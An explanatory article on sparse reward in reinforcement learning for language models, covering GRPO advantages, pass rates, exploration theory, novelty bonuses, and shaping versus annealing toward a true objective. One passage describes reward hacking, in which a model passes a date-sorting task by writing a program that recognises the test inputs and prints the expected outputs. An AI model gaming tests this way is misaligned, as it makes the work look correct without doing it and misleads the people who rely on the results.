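# Sparse reward in reinforcement learning: partial credit, shaping, discounting and annealing toward the true objective

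## Reinforcement learning and what makes a reward sparse

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, without being given the correct actions in advance. The program acts, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour to make high scores more common. Engineers have long trained game-playing systems and robot controllers this way, and it is now a standard stage in training large language models. The method works only if some attempts score better than others. If a task rewards only complete success, a beginner may fail every time and get the same score every time, which leaves it nothing to learn from. This problem is called sparse reward. Designers respond by adding help, such as partial credit or worked examples, but they then have to find out whether the learner can do the real task without it.

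### The vocabulary, on one small task

Suppose a language model must write a program that sorts a list of dates, and ten tests check the program. The model receives a reward of 1 if the program passes all ten tests, and 0 otherwise.

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) describe how a task like this fits the standard framework in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*. The *state* is the task description plus whatever the model has written of the program so far. An *action* is the choice of the next token, which is a word or part of one. The *policy* is the rule for choosing actions, and for a language model it is the probability distribution over next tokens that the network computes in each state. A *rollout* is one complete attempt, from the task description to the end of a finished program.

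The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a rollout. Designers often count later rewards for less, by means of a *discount factor* γ (gamma) between 0 and 1:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 1, delay does not reduce the value of a reward. If γ = 0.99 and a program has 100 tokens, the reward of 1 at the end is discounted to 0.99⁹⁹, or about 0.37, when the model chooses its first token.

The *value function* gives the expected return from each state under the current policy. In the date-sorting task with γ = 1, a state's value is the probability of success from there. If a quarter of the model's programs pass, the value of the starting state, before the model has written anything, is 0.25. The *advantage* of an action is the expected return after taking it, minus the value of the state in which it was taken. If 40 per cent of the programs that open by importing a standard date library pass,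 the import line, counted as one action, has an advantage of 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15.

### How the policy changes

Policy-gradient methods raise the probability of actions that did better than average and lower the probability of those that did worse. Write θ for the network's adjustable parameters. After a rollout, the basic update is

change in θ = α · Σₜ Aₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability the policy gave the token it chose at step t, and ∇ log π is the direction of parameter change that raises that probability fastest. Aₜ is an estimate of the token's advantage, and α is a small step size. A positive advantage makes the token more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and an advantage of zero leaves its probability unchanged.

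The difficulty is estimating Aₜ. REINFORCE, the oldest method of the family, uses the return of a single rollout, which is correct on average but varies widely from one rollout to the next. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) explains step by step the usual remedy of subtracting a *baseline*, a number that may depend on the state but not on the action. Because the probabilities of all the actions in a state sum to one, the subtraction doesn't change the average update. A good baseline also makes individual updates vary much less. The natural choice is the value of the state, since return minus value is an estimate of the advantage.

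But this requires an estimate of the value. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm, trains a second network, called a critic, to estimate it. The critic is typically about as large as the model itself.

### Training in groups

The Chinese company DeepSeek found a cheaper way, which it introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) under the name Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. There is no critic. For each prompt the model writes a whole group of rollouts (64 per question in DeepSeek's own experiment), a scorer gives each one a reward, and the group's average serves as the baseline:

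Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Every token in rollout i then receives the same advantage Aᵢ, and the update proceeds as before. To keep the policy from moving too far, the objective also clips large changes in a token's probability and includes a KL penalty that pulls the policy back towards a fixed reference model.

Suppose the model writes eight date-sorting programs and two pass. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing program has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. The update makes everything in the two passing programs somewhat more likely and everything in the six failing ones somewhat less likely. Some later versions, including the one *Range-GRPO* (2026) builds on, don't divide by the standard deviation, so the advantages are +0.75 and −0.25.

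If all eight programs fail, every reward is 0 and the average is 0, so all eight advantages are 0. The reward then contributes nothing to the update, even if one program passed nine tests and another was a page of gibberish. Scoring failures as −1 instead of 0 doesn't help, because the average drops along with the rewards. *BV-Blend* (2026) contains a short general proof: if every reward in the group equals some constant c, the numerator of the advantage is c − c, which is 0. (The denominator is also 0, so the formula in that proof adds a small constant to it.) The same thing happens when all eight programs pass, or when a more generous scheme gives a tenth of a point per test and all eight pass exactly three.

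This is common in practice. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reports a run on MATH, a collection of competition problems, in which 58.77 per cent of 16,882 training steps produced groups of eight with no variation in reward. On those steps, only the KL penalty affected the update. The proportion rose from 53.6 per cent early in training to 61.8 per cent late. The count includes both prompts on which the model always fails and prompts it has mastered, so the rise does not necessarily mean that the model failed more often.

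The all-fail groups are the ones that matter for sparse reward. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) uses the term "dead zone" for problems that a model almost never solves within a group. Ordinary GRPO solved only about 35 per cent of the paper's hard problems, even with sixteen attempts at each. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) finds a strong negative correlation between the share of problems with no correct rollout and performance across training checkpoints (r = −0.86). This is weaker evidence that all-fail groups hold back training than it looks, because a worse model would fail more problems outright even if they did not.

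One response is to discard the uninformative groups. *DAPO* (2025) describes an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University that keeps sampling prompts until the batch contains only groups with both right and wrong answers. Adding this filter as the last of several changes raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 42 to 50. The filter makes better use of each update, but it does nothing for the hard prompts. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) makes this objection, arguing that with a fixed group size, the prompts a model seldom solves are the most likely to be discarded, and training drifts towards problems of middling difficulty.

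### Sparse for whom?

A reward is *sparse* when nearly every rollout from the current policy receives the same value, usually zero. The definition includes the policy because an all-or-nothing reward based on the same ten tests can leave one model with nothing to learn from while regularly giving another useful comparisons. Many authors, Clay and colleagues among them, instead call any all-or-nothing reward sparse.

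The dependence is easy to quantify. Let p be the *pass rate*, the probability that one rollout succeeds fully. For a pass/fail reward and a group of g independent rollouts, *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) derives the expected variance of the rewards within the group:

p(1 − p)(g − 1)/g

This is largest at p = ½ and reaches zero only at p = 0 and p = 1. If a model passes half the time, fewer than 1 in 100 groups of eight have identical rewards. If it passes 0.5% of the time, about 96 in 100 groups are all failures. The tests are the same for both models, which differ only in what they write.

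Clay and colleagues showed the consequences by training several small language models with a reward for producing one particular line from a film and nothing for a near miss. They repeated the training on copies of the models that they had first fine-tuned on the line, so those copies started with a higher chance of producing it. The table gives the probability of producing the line before and after reinforcement learning.

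| Model | Unmodified, before | Unmodified, after | Fine-tuned first, before | Fine-tuned first, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 42.8% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | 28.75% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 14.04% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.96% | 92.5% |

The reward is the same in every run. It was informative enough for Qwen2-7B to learn from, although the model took about 40 training steps to start improving. Qwen3-1.7B reached only 10 per cent from its own starting point, but nearly 100 per cent from a better one. Qwen3-8B, the largest of the four models, learned nothing because it never produced the line, so size did not determine which models learned. A "strong" model here is one that already succeeds occasionally at the task.

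There is no fixed pass rate at which a reward stops being sparse. When Clay and colleagues trained another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on a single AIME problem, it started at 3.9 per cent, slightly higher than Qwen2-7B had on the film line, and stalled at about 10 per cent. A copy that started at 26.6 per cent reached 85.9 per cent. How much a model can learn from a few successes presumably depends on the task, the size of the groups and the length of training.

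### Delay, noise and the wrong reward

Three other troubles often accompany sparse reward, and each can occur without it.

A reward is *delayed* when it arrives long after the actions that earned it. A chess player who faces an equal opponent and learns only from the final result wins and loses often, so the reward isn't sparse, but it is hard to tell which of forty moves won the game. GRPO has an extreme form of this problem. Mishra and colleagues prove that with a single reward at the end and no discounting, it gives every token in a rollout the same credit. If a date-sorting program passes because of one clever line, the update reinforces the comments and blank lines just as much. *DeepSeekMath* distinguishes between an *outcome reward*, given once for the final result, and a *process reward*, given for intermediate steps. A reward can also be sparse without being delayed, as when a learner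 must guess a six-digit code and is told immediately whether the guess was right.

A *noisy* reward varies for reasons unrelated to the quality of the attempt. The *DAPO* team ran into an example. Their system cut off answers that exceeded a maximum length and penalised them, so that a sound piece of reasoning could receive a bad score merely for being long. When the team stopped learning from the truncated answers, the model's AIME score rose from 30 to 36. The extreme case is a reward drawn at random, which Clay and colleagues also tried. Random numbers between 0 and 1 practically never tie, so a group of them would give every rollout a non-zero advantage, and the policy would move at every step without any guidance as to where. One of their models, OLMo 3, trained in this way on 100 mathematics prompts, fell from 86 per cent to about 32 on a test of school arithmetic problems. (A Qwen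 model specialised in mathematics actually improved under similar treatment. Clay and colleagues attribute this to the reinforcement of correct answers that were already probable.)

Finally, a reward may be *hard to specify*, meaning that no available measurement quite matches what the designer wants. Suppose the designer wants a program that sorts any list of dates, and the model earns full marks by writing one that recognises the ten test inputs and prints the expected outputs. The reward is frequent and free of noise, but it rewards the wrong thing. Earning a high reward in a way that defeats its purpose is usually called *reward hacking*. More training is sometimes what a learner with a sparse reward needs, but here more training on the same tests will only make the problem worse.

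### Objective, auxiliary reward and hint

The remaining terms concern the help a designer may offer. The *true objective* is the reward the designer ultimately wants maximised. In the date-sorting task, it is the pass/fail reward for all ten tests. Those tests may not capture everything one could want from a program, but that concerns the choice of objective and applies with or without help.

An *auxiliary reward* is any reward used in training that is not part of the true objective. A standard notation appears in Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a presentation of a paper of the same name by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell. If R is the original reward and F the addition, the learner trains on

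R′ = R + F

and the designer still judges the resulting policy by R. In the running example, F might pay a tenth of a point for each test passed.

A *hint* is any extra information that helps a learner reach the true objective, whether or not it takes the form of a reward. The tenth of a point per test can serve as a hint, and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed treating auxiliary rewards as hints to be withdrawn during training. The designer could also keep the reward at pass or fail and give hints another way, by showing the model a correct program for a similar task or by supplying the first half of a solution and asking for the rest.

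## How rarely undirected search finds reward

The value of a hint depends on how long the learner would have searched without it. For example, a learner might have to open a combination lock by entering ten digits, one per step. The correct sequence earns a reward of 1, and every other sequence earns 0. There are 10¹⁰ sequences, so a learner that picks digits at random needs about 10 billion tries on average. Avoiding codes that have already failed only halves this number.

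Now suppose the lock clicks after each correct digit. The learner hits on the first digit after about ten random guesses, keeps it and turns to the second. Ten digits at ten guesses each make about 100 guesses. With A actions and T steps, the click cuts the cost from about Aᵀ to about A × T. Rarer clicks fall in between, and the cost climbs steeply as they get further apart:

| The lock clicks after every | Random guesses needed, on average |
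|---|---|
| digit | 10 × 10 = 100 |
| 2 digits | 5 × 10² = 500 |
| 5 digits | 2 × 10⁵ = 200,000 |
| 10 digits | 10¹⁰ = 10 billion |

### The same arithmetic for groups of rollouts

A language model in group training rarely faces odds as bad as one in 10 billion, but much milder odds are enough to stall it. With a pass rate of 0.001 and groups of 16 rollouts, the probability that a group contains no success is 0.999¹⁶, or 98.4 per cent. Only about one group in 63 has the differing rewards that GRPO needs to learn, and a group would need nearly 700 rollouts for an even chance of at least one success.

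Information theory gives another view of the same shortage. A pass/fail reward carries at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits per rollout. At a pass rate of one half this is a full bit. At 0.001 it is about 0.011 bits. A success would carry about 10 bits, but it comes once in a thousand attempts, and each failure carries only 0.0014 bits because failure was nearly certain anyway. The lock's code amounts to about 33 bits. The first try at a silent lock yields some 3.5 billionths of a bit, while a guess at one digit of a clicking lock yields almost half a bit. These figures are ceilings. GRPO doesn't extract even the 0.0014 bits from a failure when the whole group fails.

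### When search is exponential and when it is not

Early theory showed that the exponential search time depends partly on how the designer formulates the problem. Q-learning keeps a table of estimates, Q(s, a), of the return from taking action a in state s, and picks the action with the highest estimate. Suppose every estimate starts at 0 and only reaching the goal gives a reward. No estimate changes before the first success, so all actions tie and the learner moves at random. In some mazes, a random walk takes exponentially long to reach the exit.

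Koenig and Simmons (1992), in *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning Applied to Finding Shortest Paths*, showed that either of two small changes makes the search polynomial: charging the learner for every action, or starting the table with high values. *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* later gave tight bounds. With a charge of 1 per action, the update after each step is

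Q(s, a) ← −1 + γ · maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next state. An action falls below 0 as soon as the learner tries it, while untried actions stay at 0 and therefore look better, so the learner keeps moving towards what it has not yet done. In the workshop paper *Exploration with and without a Map*, Koenig and Simmons put the worst case at the order of n³ steps for n states. They also constructed a maze in which any algorithm that starts without knowledge may need n³/6 − n/6 steps, so no cleverer method can beat the cubic rate everywhere. Drawing a map of the explored part helps in some mazes, and in one it lowers the cost from the order of n³ to n².

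The per-step penalty doesn't indicate where the goal is. It works because Q-learning stores a separate value for every action in every state and updates that value immediately. In GRPO, the same penalty would cancel out in a group of equally long failures, just as a score of −1 for each failure does.

The result assumes a finite set of states, deterministic actions, a learner that can tell which state it is in, and a route from every state to every other. The length of the search depends heavily on n, the number of states. Suppose a wrong digit resets the lock and the learner can see how many correct digits it has entered. The lock then has 11 states, and the search takes thousands of steps at most. (The click is now part of what the learner observes instead of part of the reward.) If the learner sees only the digits it has typed, there are about 11 billion states, and a number of steps polynomial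 in n can still be too many to be practical. A language model is in the second situation because its state is everything written so far.

### The reward horizon

In *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, Laud and DeJong (2003) removed the total number of states from the calculation. Their *reward horizon* is roughly the number of decisions a learner must make before it gets accurate feedback on the first of them. More exactly, a task has reward horizon H if two conditions hold. First, from any state the best policy visits, a search H steps deep must identify the best first action, with at most a small chance of error. Second, the noise in the returns must stay bounded relative to the gap between the best short policy and its alternatives, so that a reasonable number of samples can tell them apart.

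For a reward horizon of H, the algorithm that Laud and DeJong analyse samples every H-step policy from the current state, fixes the best first action, and repeats the process from the next state. If actions are deterministic, there are Aᴴ such policies, so the amount of sampling grows exponentially with H. It grows only slightly faster than linearly with the number of states the best policy visits, and states off that path don't affect it. A silent lock has a reward horizon of 10 and a clicking lock has one of 1, which accounts for the top and bottom rows of the table above.

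They then tested the idea on ordinary Q-learning with a simulated two-legged walker that took about 30 actions per episode. They already had a shaping reward that worked well, and they varied how often the walker received it, each time giving the average over the interval. The walker first averaged 11 metres after 1,400 episodes when the shaping reward came at every action, 2,700 when it came at every fifth, 4,500 at every fifteenth, and 7,000 without it. Learning slowed as the interval grew, as predicted, but the growth was nowhere near exponential, since an interval fifteen times as long took only about three times as many episodes. The bound describes an algorithm that tries every short policy, which Q-learning does not do. The walker also presumably learned something from the distance it covered, even without shaping. The reward horizon is therefore a good guide to which of two reward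 schemes will be faster, but not to the size of the difference.

### Vanishing gradients

Sparse reward can make the objective of a policy-gradient method nearly flat. On the silent lock, let pᵢ be the probability that the policy enters the correct i-th digit. The chance of opening the lock is p₁p₂…p₁₀, so its slope with respect to p₁ is p₂p₃…p₁₀. For an untrained policy with every pᵢ at 0.1, this is 10⁻⁹. If each click adds 0.1 to the reward, the slope is about 0.11, roughly a hundred million times steeper. The policy is equally bad in both cases, but only with the clicks is the gradient large enough to guide improvement.

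*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019), by Agarwal, Kakade, Lee and Mahajan, analyses a chain of H + 2 states with a reward only at the far end, where just one of the four actions in each state leads towards it. The paper proves that, for long chains, the size of the gradient is at most (1/3)^(H/4) for any policy that gives that action a probability below ¼ in every state. Many higher derivatives are just as small, so using curvature doesn't help either. With H = 1,000, the bound is below 10⁻¹¹⁹, even though the policy's value is more than 100 below the best possible.

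The theorem concerns exact gradients. A learner that estimates its gradient from rollouts is worse off, because its estimate will almost always be exactly zero. A tiny gradient can therefore mean either that the policy is nearly optimal or that it almost never visits the states where it could learn to do better.

The theorem assumes that every attempt begins at the same end of the chain, and the bound would not apply if some attempts started nearer the goal. It also covers only methods that follow the policy gradient. According to the paper, algorithms designed to explore, such as R-MAX, solve the same chain in polynomial time, which agrees with Koenig and Simmons.

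### The effective horizon

Reinforcement learning with random exploration often works despite these worst cases. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, the worst-case bound is about 10²⁵ steps of experience, yet PPO and DQN (Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table) both solve it in under 1.5 million. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) looked for a measure that would explain such successes. They compiled complete tables of the states, actions and rewards in 155 deterministic environments from Atari games, Procgen games and small gridworlds.

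In 104 of the 155 environments, it is optimal to choose the action with the best average result if every later action is random. A learner in one of these environments needs only to notice that random play goes slightly better after one action than after another, and doesn't have to stumble on the whole solution. PPO found an optimal policy in 80 of these 104 environments, but in only 15 of the other 51.

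The *effective horizon* generalises this observation, by way of a simple algorithm:

1. From the current state, take each possible sequence of k actions.
2. Complete the episode at random m times after each sequence, and average the returns.
3. Fix the first action of the best sequence, move one step on, and repeat.

Over T steps, this takes T²Aᵏm = T²A^(k + log_A m) steps of experience. The effective horizon is the smallest value of k + log_A m that gives at least an even chance of finding the optimal policy.

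On the silent lock with k = 1, a random completion of the correct first digit opens the lock once in 10⁹ times. The algorithm needs on the order of 10⁹ completions to distinguish that digit from the others, so the effective horizon is about 1 + 9 = 10, the full length of the code. Suppose instead that the lock gives no feedback until the last digit, then displays how many of the ten were right. A correct first digit now raises the average score from 0.9 to 1.9, which a few dozen completions are enough to detect, and the effective horizon drops to about 2.5. The reward is still delayed, but the search is no longer exponential because the reward is no longer sparse. Laidlaw and colleagues give a similar example in which postponing every reward to the end of the episode leaves the effective horizon essentially unchanged.

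Across the environments that PPO solved, the measure had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the amount of experience PPO needed, compared with 0.24 for the worst-case bound. (PPO's and DQN's requirements correlate with each other at 0.77.) The typical prediction was off by a factor of about 30, and a simple threshold predicted with 86 per cent accuracy whether PPO would succeed within five million steps. The measure was less good at predicting how shaping rewards would change training time, a question closer to the choice of hints. Across 77 versions of the gridworlds with shaping rewards, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. An older measure reached 0.70 for DQN.

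The definition assumes deterministic outcomes and a small set of actions, and computing the measure requires a full table of the environment. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023) extends it to games with random outcomes, but in some of them PPO or DQN succeeds where the theory's own algorithm fails. The measure also ignores generalisation, a network's ability to apply what it learned in one state to similar states, which is a serious omission for language models.

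### What pretraining changes

The calculations above that assume random actions do not describe a language model's search. The film line in the experiment by Clay and colleagues has fourteen words. A program that drew fourteen tokens uniformly from a vocabulary of 100,000 would produce any given sequence once in 10⁷⁰ attempts. Qwen3-1.7B produced the line about once in 200 attempts because pretraining had already eliminated nearly all of the search.

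The chance of finding reward therefore depends on the total probability that the pretrained model assigns to all the outputs that would earn it. For the date-sorting task, these are all the programs that pass the ten tests. The total can still be tiny, because the probability of each output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a solution needs 100 particular tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.99, it writes the solution 37 per cent of the time. At 0.9 per token, it does so about once in 38,000 attempts.

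To check that the prior was the cause, Clay and colleagues also lowered it. They fine-tuned copies of their models against the film line until its measured probability was zero, then trained them with the same all-or-nothing reward. Every suppressed copy stayed at zero, including that of Qwen2-7B, whose original version had learned the line.

The effective horizon can easily account for a prior, because its random completions can be drawn from any starting policy. Laidlaw and colleagues calculated it this way for 82 environments, where they started PPO from policies trained on human play or on similar games. They report that it accurately predicted how much these starting policies would help.

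### Can outcome rewards reach what the base model never samples?

If reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already produces, the model's prior seems to limit what training can achieve. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argued that it does in current practice. The paper used *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k rollouts succeeds, to compare models before and after training with outcome rewards in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better at k = 1, but the base models caught up and passed them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On one set of science problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about nine percentage points higher than its trained version at k = 128.

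Training can raise a model's average success rate while reducing the range of problems it can solve. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 10 per cent of the time, and after training it solves the first every time and the second never. Pass@1 rises from 10 to 50 per cent, but pass@64 falls from 99.9 to 50 per cent.

Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the 25 hardest school arithmetic problems it solved, and found at least one valid derivation for 24 of them. This suggests that the base models weren't just guessing, which a mathematics grader can't rule out because it checks only the final answer. The trained models' solutions were also already fairly probable under the base models. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's solutions, did widen the range of problems the model could solve.

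By contrast, *ProRL* (2025, short for "prolonged reinforcement learning") argues that training for much longer, on more varied tasks, does lead to solutions that the base model fails to find. Sparse reward doesn't rule this out. When every attempt in a group fails, the model learns nothing from that problem, but what it learns on problems it sometimes solves may raise its chances on one it has never solved.

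It is also hard to show that a model never samples a solution. After 1,024 failures in a row, the pass rate could still be nearly 0.3 per cent, which is high enough to learn from given sufficient rollouts.

The evidence from 2026 mostly supports Yue and colleagues' claim that standard training narrows the range of problems a model can solve. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) sorts problems by how often the base model solves them, and finds that the losses come mainly from problems it solved unreliably. Training commits the model to one approach, and it loses the rarer approaches that occasionally succeeded. Problems the base model almost never solved contribute little to the decline, because it had few successes on them to lose.

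Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared a trained model with its base model token by token. They had Qwen3-4B-Base write answers to 120 AIME problems, but substituted the trained model's most likely token wherever it differed from the base model's, which was at about 4 per cent of positions. The base model alone scored 10.0 per cent, the trained model 19.3 per cent, and the base model with substitutions 18.4 per cent, so the substitutions recovered about nine tenths of the gain from training. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model usually did, recovered about a third. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model with substitutions solved 67.5 per cent of the problems and the trained model 61.4 per cent.

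Most of the ability was evidently already in the base model. But this does not show that the base model would have found the same solutions on its own, because each borrowed token changes the text generated after it, and the mixture's answers were nearly twice as long as the base model's. Zhang and colleagues say the larger question is still debated.

Clay and colleagues attribute the limit to the reward rather than to reinforcement learning itself. On their single AIME problem, where training with the pass/fail reward had stalled, a reward for intermediate steps raised the pass rate to 92.2 per cent. This is strong evidence that denser feedback speeds learning. It is weaker evidence that denser feedback creates abilities, because the model's starting pass rate of 3.9 per cent already implies about a 92 per cent chance of at least one correct answer in 64 attempts (pass@64). The copy of the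 model whose success rate had been suppressed to zero is a better test. Its average score for intermediate steps rose to about 0.6, but it still never reached the correct answer.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts the diagnosis and argues that a graded sequence of tasks can move the boundary, because some outside structure must produce the first successes. Synthetic tasks, such as the DELTA experiment's programming problems or path-finding on star-shaped graphs, allow cleaner tests of such claims because the experimenter controls their difficulty.

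### Novelty bonuses

A *novelty bonus* is an auxiliary reward for reaching states unlike those the learner has seen before, and it requires no knowledge of the solution. The learner trains on r + λb, where r is the task's reward, b is the bonus and λ is a small weight. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) compares two versions. E3B bases the bonus on how much each observation differs from the others in the same episode. NovelD gives a bonus when the learner moves from familiar to unfamiliar states, and only on the first visit to a state in an episode.

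On a lock that displays the number of correct digits so far, a novelty bonus would work almost as well as the click, because every correct digit leads to a display the learner has seldom seen. On a silent lock, every untried code is equally new, so the bonus would only stop the learner from repeating itself, which saves half of the 10 billion tries. Novelty is useful when unfamiliar states tend to lie on the way to the goal, but the bonus contains no information about whether they do. This is a severe problem for language models, because nearly all strings of tokens are both new and worthless.

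The experiments by Malegaonkar and colleagues distinguish between finding something and being able to use it. In one task, the learner must discover an invisible path, and each false step sends it back to the start. Adding the E3B bonus raised the success rate of one network with a capable memory from 17 to 63 per cent. The LSTM, a standard memory network, improved only from 14 to 17 per cent. A network without memory fell from 6 per cent to zero, because it kept visiting new squares and could not retain what it found there. In another task, the learner had to repeat a sequence shown to it on a fixed schedule. It had nothing to search for, and the bonuses made almost no difference.

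A bonus can also help a learner recover when the reward discourages exploration. When the team added a small penalty for each step off the invisible path, every network stopped exploring and scored zero, even though the best policy would never have incurred the penalty. Adding either bonus brought most of the networks with memory back to about their earlier scores.

However, E3B hurt performance when the reward already gave credit for progress along the path. One network reached 75 per cent without the bonus but only 61 per cent with it. Neither bonus guarantees that the policy that maximises the combined reward is also the best policy for the task.

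## Whether an auxiliary reward changes the goal or only helps to reach it

A learner that trains on R + F has, strictly speaking, a new task, because the algorithm looks for the policy with the highest total reward, whatever the designer intended F to do. Suppose that in the date-sorting task, policy A passes all ten tests in one attempt out of five and fails every test in the others, while policy B passes exactly nine tests every time. Under the true objective, A scores 0.2 on average and B scores 0. If F adds a tenth of a point per test passed, A averages 0.4 and B averages 0.9. A policy that always passes all ten tests is still the best under both rewards, but F has reversed the ranking of A and B, which a learner might well meet before it finds that policy.

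### Christiano's argument

Christiano suggests treating F as something other than a new goal. A post on reward engineering, the work of turning human preferences into a reward, takes the example of an agent that writes an email. Almost every possible string of characters is nonsense, and one piece of nonsense is about as bad as another. The usual remedy is to loosen the reward until it forms a "trail of breadcrumbs" towards good emails. Christiano considers the trail important but thinks that changing the reward is the wrong way to lay it, at least conceptually. The argument runs roughly as follows:

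1. The problem statement should stay fixed. Difficulty in training does not alter what counts as a good email.
2. A proxy reward is side information about how to succeed at that problem.
3. A learner can rely on the proxy early in training and drop it later.
4. The designer should therefore anneal the reward from the proxy to the true objective, and should not redefine the objective.

Christiano's examples of proxies are partial credit for promising behaviour, artificially high discount rates, careful shaping, and rewards adjusted so that small victories affect learning even though they don't matter in themselves. Christiano sees demonstrations of success as hints of the same kind, and hopes that learning algorithms will eventually learn to use all such information on their own. The argument is short and conceptual, and evidence for its premises has to come from other work.

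### Keeping the problem statement fixed

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto argue even more strictly for a fixed problem statement in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their standard textbook on reinforcement learning. They write that the reward should communicate "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". A chess program should be rewarded for winning but not for taking pieces, because it might otherwise find a way to take pieces while losing the game. They would put knowledge of how to win in the initial policy or value function.

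Experience can correct an initial value function. If a designer starts a chess program with one that rates an extra queen too highly, the updates lower that estimate when the program loses games in which it had an extra queen. If the designer instead added a reward for capturing the queen, the program would keep receiving that reward in every game where it did so. GRPO has no value function to initialise, but a designer can still set the initial policy, as Clay and colleagues did when they fine-tuned their models on the film line before reinforcement learning.

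The line between "what" and "how" is less firm than the chess example suggests, because the same reward term can be part of the objective for one designer and auxiliary for another. Sutton and Barto also describe a walking robot that earns reward at each step for moving forward, a maze runner that loses a point per step, and a robot arm that receives a small penalty for jerky movements. All three rewards are dense, and they are legitimate if the designer wants distance, speed and smoothness, respectively. For a designer who only wants the maze runner to get out eventually, the lost point per step is a hint, though it can be a powerful one, as Koenig and Simmons showed.

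A sparse reward may also be the wrong objective. One of the chapter's exercises describes a maze runner that earns 1 for escaping and 0 otherwise, without discounting, and shows no improvement. Every escape earns the same reward however long it takes, so the objective doesn't favor faster escapes. The designer needs to correct the objective, because an auxiliary reward would only hide the mistake.

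Later in the book, Sutton and Barto accept a temporary change of reward. They recommend shaping in the sense used by the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who trained animals in stages. The designer starts with a reward that the learner's current behaviour often earns, and gradually modifies it towards the original one. This is close to Christiano's proposal. Their rule excludes help that stays in the reward permanently.

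### Whether a proxy is only information

Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, give a simple example of an auxiliary reward that backfires. A designer wants a robot to reach a goal square quickly, and a reward of −1 per step expresses exactly that. If the designer instead gives a reward of 1 for every step towards the goal, the robot can step back and forth for ever, collecting reward without arriving. Adding a penalty of 1 for every step that does not approach the goal prevents this, but it makes the reward depend on the designer's map. If someone moves the goal, or the designer misjudged the route, the robot will learn to follow the wrong route.

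Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined how researchers handle this in practice. They collected 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, most from leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They studied ten closely, writing to the researchers for missing details and applying eight simple checks to the rewards.

They were confident that 13 of the 19 papers used shaping, such as rewards for staying near the centre of the lane, keeping away from other cars or steering straight. Eight of the 13 were among the ten papers they studied closely. None of those eight separated the true objective from the shaping rewards or discussed whether shaping might change the best policy. Two acknowledged that they used shaping, and one of these reported a drawback of shaping, which was that its cars in a racing game kept to the centre of the track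 instead of taking the best line.

A shaping term can serve as information about how to succeed only if the designer has defined success separately. These eight papers each used a single combined reward, so there was no separate objective to anneal toward.

Another check compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car. Nine of the ten papers gave enough detail for the calculation, and seven of those nine rewards scored the crash higher. This mistake is easy to make. If each stretch of road earns 1 point and a crash subtracts 1, a car that crashes after four stretches ends with 3 points and a parked car with 0.

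For a reward that ranks the crash below parking, the team asked how much risk it tolerates. They looked for the probability of arrival, p, at which driving and staying parked have equal value:

G(parked) = p · G(arrives) + (1 − p) · G(crashes)

If parking returns 0, arriving returns 10 and crashing returns −50, driving and parking have the same expected return when the probability of arriving, p, is 5/6. A driver who crashes on one trip in six would then score as well as a parked car. If the route is 10 km long and each crash happens halfway, that is one crash every 55 km. Under even the strictest of the nine published rewards, a driver could crash 2,000 times as often as the team's rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17 and still score as well as a parked car.

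These figures come from a small sample, and the nine rewards include the one for the racing game. They also concern the balance between progress and collisions, both of which belong in a true objective, so they are evidence of badly specified goals at least as much as of harmful hints. Both faults probably come from designing rewards by trial and error. All eight research teams that described their design process had adjusted the reward this way until the car drove acceptably, and Knox reports that 92 per cent of 24 experienced practitioners had designed their latest reward by the same method. Knox and colleagues do not object to tuning a separate shaping term like this, because it is part of the solution, whereas tuning the only reward changes the problem to suit one algorithm.

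Their warning against shaping still allows temporary help. If the collision penalty has its full weight from the start, a poor driver may learn never to leave the parking space. They suggest that the designer start with a small penalty and raise it to its true weight as the driving improves. This is annealing, and the designer must decide on the true weight beforehand. Permanent shaping can also be safe in special cases, since one family of shaping rewards provably leaves the best policy unchanged.

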